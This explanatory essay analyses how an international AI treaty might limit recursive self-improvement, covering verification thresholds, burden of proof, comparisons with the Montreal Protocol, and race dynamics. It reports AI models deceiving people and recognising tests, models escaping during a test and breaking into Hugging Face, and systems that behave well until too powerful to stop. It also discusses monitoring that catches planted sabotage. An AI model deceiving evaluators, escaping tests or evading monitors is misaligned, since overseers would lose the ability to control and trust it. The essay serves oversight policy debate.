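Fisheries managers reduce the catch before a stock reaches its limit. An AI treaty with the same kind of rule would need something to measure, such as how much AI speeds up AI research. CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect want governments to limit this "recursive self-improvement" until it can be done safely, because AI already advances faster than institutions can respond. They propose a common threshold that independent experts verify, since companies now set their own thresholds, do the measuring, and judge the results.

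A clause might order a halt once research was going five times as fast as in an agreed year, which is close to the threshold OpenAI chose for itself. At a lower warning level, developers would have to accept resident inspectors and tighter security. The fisheries formula, which multiplies the limit by e^(−2s), could roughly estimate that level. If auditors' estimates of the speed-up are typically off by a factor of 1.4, s is about 0.35 and the warning level is 2.5 times the normal pace. If they are off by a factor of 2, s is about 0.69 and the warning level is only 1.25 times the normal pace, which a good year of ordinary progress might reach. So with poor measurements, the agreement would restrict developers almost immediately.

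The condition for ending the halt is also less clear. A fishing ban can end once the stock recovers, but waiting doesn't reduce an AI system's abilities, so the condition would have to concern safeguards. For example, auditors might have to plant acts of sabotage and confirm that the developer's monitoring catches nearly all of them.

Governments have no agreed way to measure AI hazards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, says AI has "no common measuring stick". It calls for federal agencies to publish hazard levels within six months, each with required safeguards, as nuclear facilities and biological laboratories already have. AI models may also be harder to measure than tuna stocks because they may behave differently when tested. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, has warned that tests show AI models can deceive people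 and recognize when they are being tested, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

### Making developers show that a system is safe

A government could also refuse permission for an AI system until its developer shows that it is safe. Independent examiners would judge the evidence, and each permit would cover only one system. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) supports a limited version, in which governments must test the most advanced models before release. CeSIA and its partners would require developers to demonstrate compliance even for systems used only internally. Their version covers more of the danger. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a test, so a rule that starts at release would have applied too late.

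Opponents can fairly object that nobody could ever supply the proof. By the 3/n rule, showing that the risk meets even a one-in-a-million limit would require about three million trials without a catastrophe. A government that demanded such proof would be banning the technology, even if it called the requirement regulation.

An agreement could require less than proof that an AI system is harmless. Under the London Protocol, applicants have to describe their waste well enough for others to assess it, but they don't have to prove it harmless. An AI developer could likewise have to establish specific claims, such as that its monitoring misses fewer than 1 percent of attempts at sabotage. Catching every one of about 300 planted attempts would support that claim, as long as the model couldn't tell the tests from real opportunities. Developers could meet this requirement for today's systems, but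 that wouldn't show that a much more capable system was safe.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence accept that it is currently impossible to prove it safe, and they consider that a reason not to build it. Their position is consistent, but it means giving up the benefits for as long as the uncertainty lasts. Governments that adopt it should defend it as a ban, as the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence do.

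### How AI differs from CFCs

Refrigerator makers had substitutes for CFCs within a few years, but there would be no such substitute for the medical advances that people hope for from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up America's lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They still consider racing ahead more dangerous overall. They also think it is more likely to lead to authoritarianism, because a few people might control the first superintelligence.

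AI also has military value, so a country that cheated on an AI treaty might gain an advantage in war, whereas cheating on the Montreal Protocol gained a country cheaper foam and refrigerators. The draft therefore borrows more from arms control than from environmental law. For example, it lets one country request an inspection of a suspicious site in another. It also protects whistleblowers, which the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a violator's data centers. If the violator had nuclear weapons, enforcing the treaty could itself cause a catastrophe.

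AI also changes too fast for the Montreal Protocol's schedule of scientific reviews every four years. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a fixed limit on training computation would in effect be 81 times looser by the next review.

Cheating would also be harder to detect, because a training run releases no gas that a foreign monitoring station could pick up. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 advanced chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A hidden center with 1,600 H100s, costing about $50 million, could finish a run at the draft's limit in a week and one ten times as large in about ten weeks. The model would be much weaker than today's best, so a single violation of this size wouldn't be a disaster, but that margin would shrink if secret research continued.

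In other ways AI is easier to control than most pollutants. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they need thousands of specialized chips, most of which come from Taiwan. The draft would give countries 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain advanced AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

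An AI treaty could start by covering only what inspectors can see, such as the largest data centers. Governments took this approach in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because underground tests were hard to detect.

The harm from AI may also be permanent, which strengthens the case for acting early. The ozone layer and bluefin tuna are recovering, even though governments acted late on both. Nobody could reverse human extinction, and a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

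### Would careful countries lose the race?

Precaution could make a catastrophe more likely if only the careful countries practice it. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between those two countries that didn't bind anyone else might gain a couple of years.

Suppose the first superintelligence determines what happens to everyone, and it has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful country builds it and a 10 percent chance if a careless one does. If the careful country stops, the risk doubles unless its rival stops too. Stopping first therefore lowers the risk only if the rival is more likely than not to follow. A government that doubts its rival would follow has a reason to continue, even if it takes the danger seriously.

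The usual reply is to make the rules bind everyone at once, so that no country has to stop before its rivals do. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's use of the main CFCs had ratified it. An AI treaty could likewise take effect only after the United States and China had ratified it. Once both had stopped, only a secret project or a country outside the treaty could cause the catastrophe. If such a project also carried a 10 percent risk, the joint halt would be safer than letting the careful country go ahead, as long as the project had less than an even chance of succeeding. The halt could therefore be safer even if inspections were imperfect. This calculation leaves out the benefits that everyone would forgo.

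Rivals may also find it easier to agree on a trigger for a future halt than on an immediate halt. A government that considers loss of control a fantasy should expect that a clause stopping development after an AI system evades shutdown in the real world would never take effect. It would object more to a trigger based on capability, because it expects AI to become very capable without doing any harm. But a trigger based on misbehavior gives no protection against a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

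A country could still leave an agreement that binds everyone at once. Under the draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A government determined to race would probably ignore those terms, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that the world cannot afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). A joint trigger could prevent such a race only if the United States and China both accept it, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.
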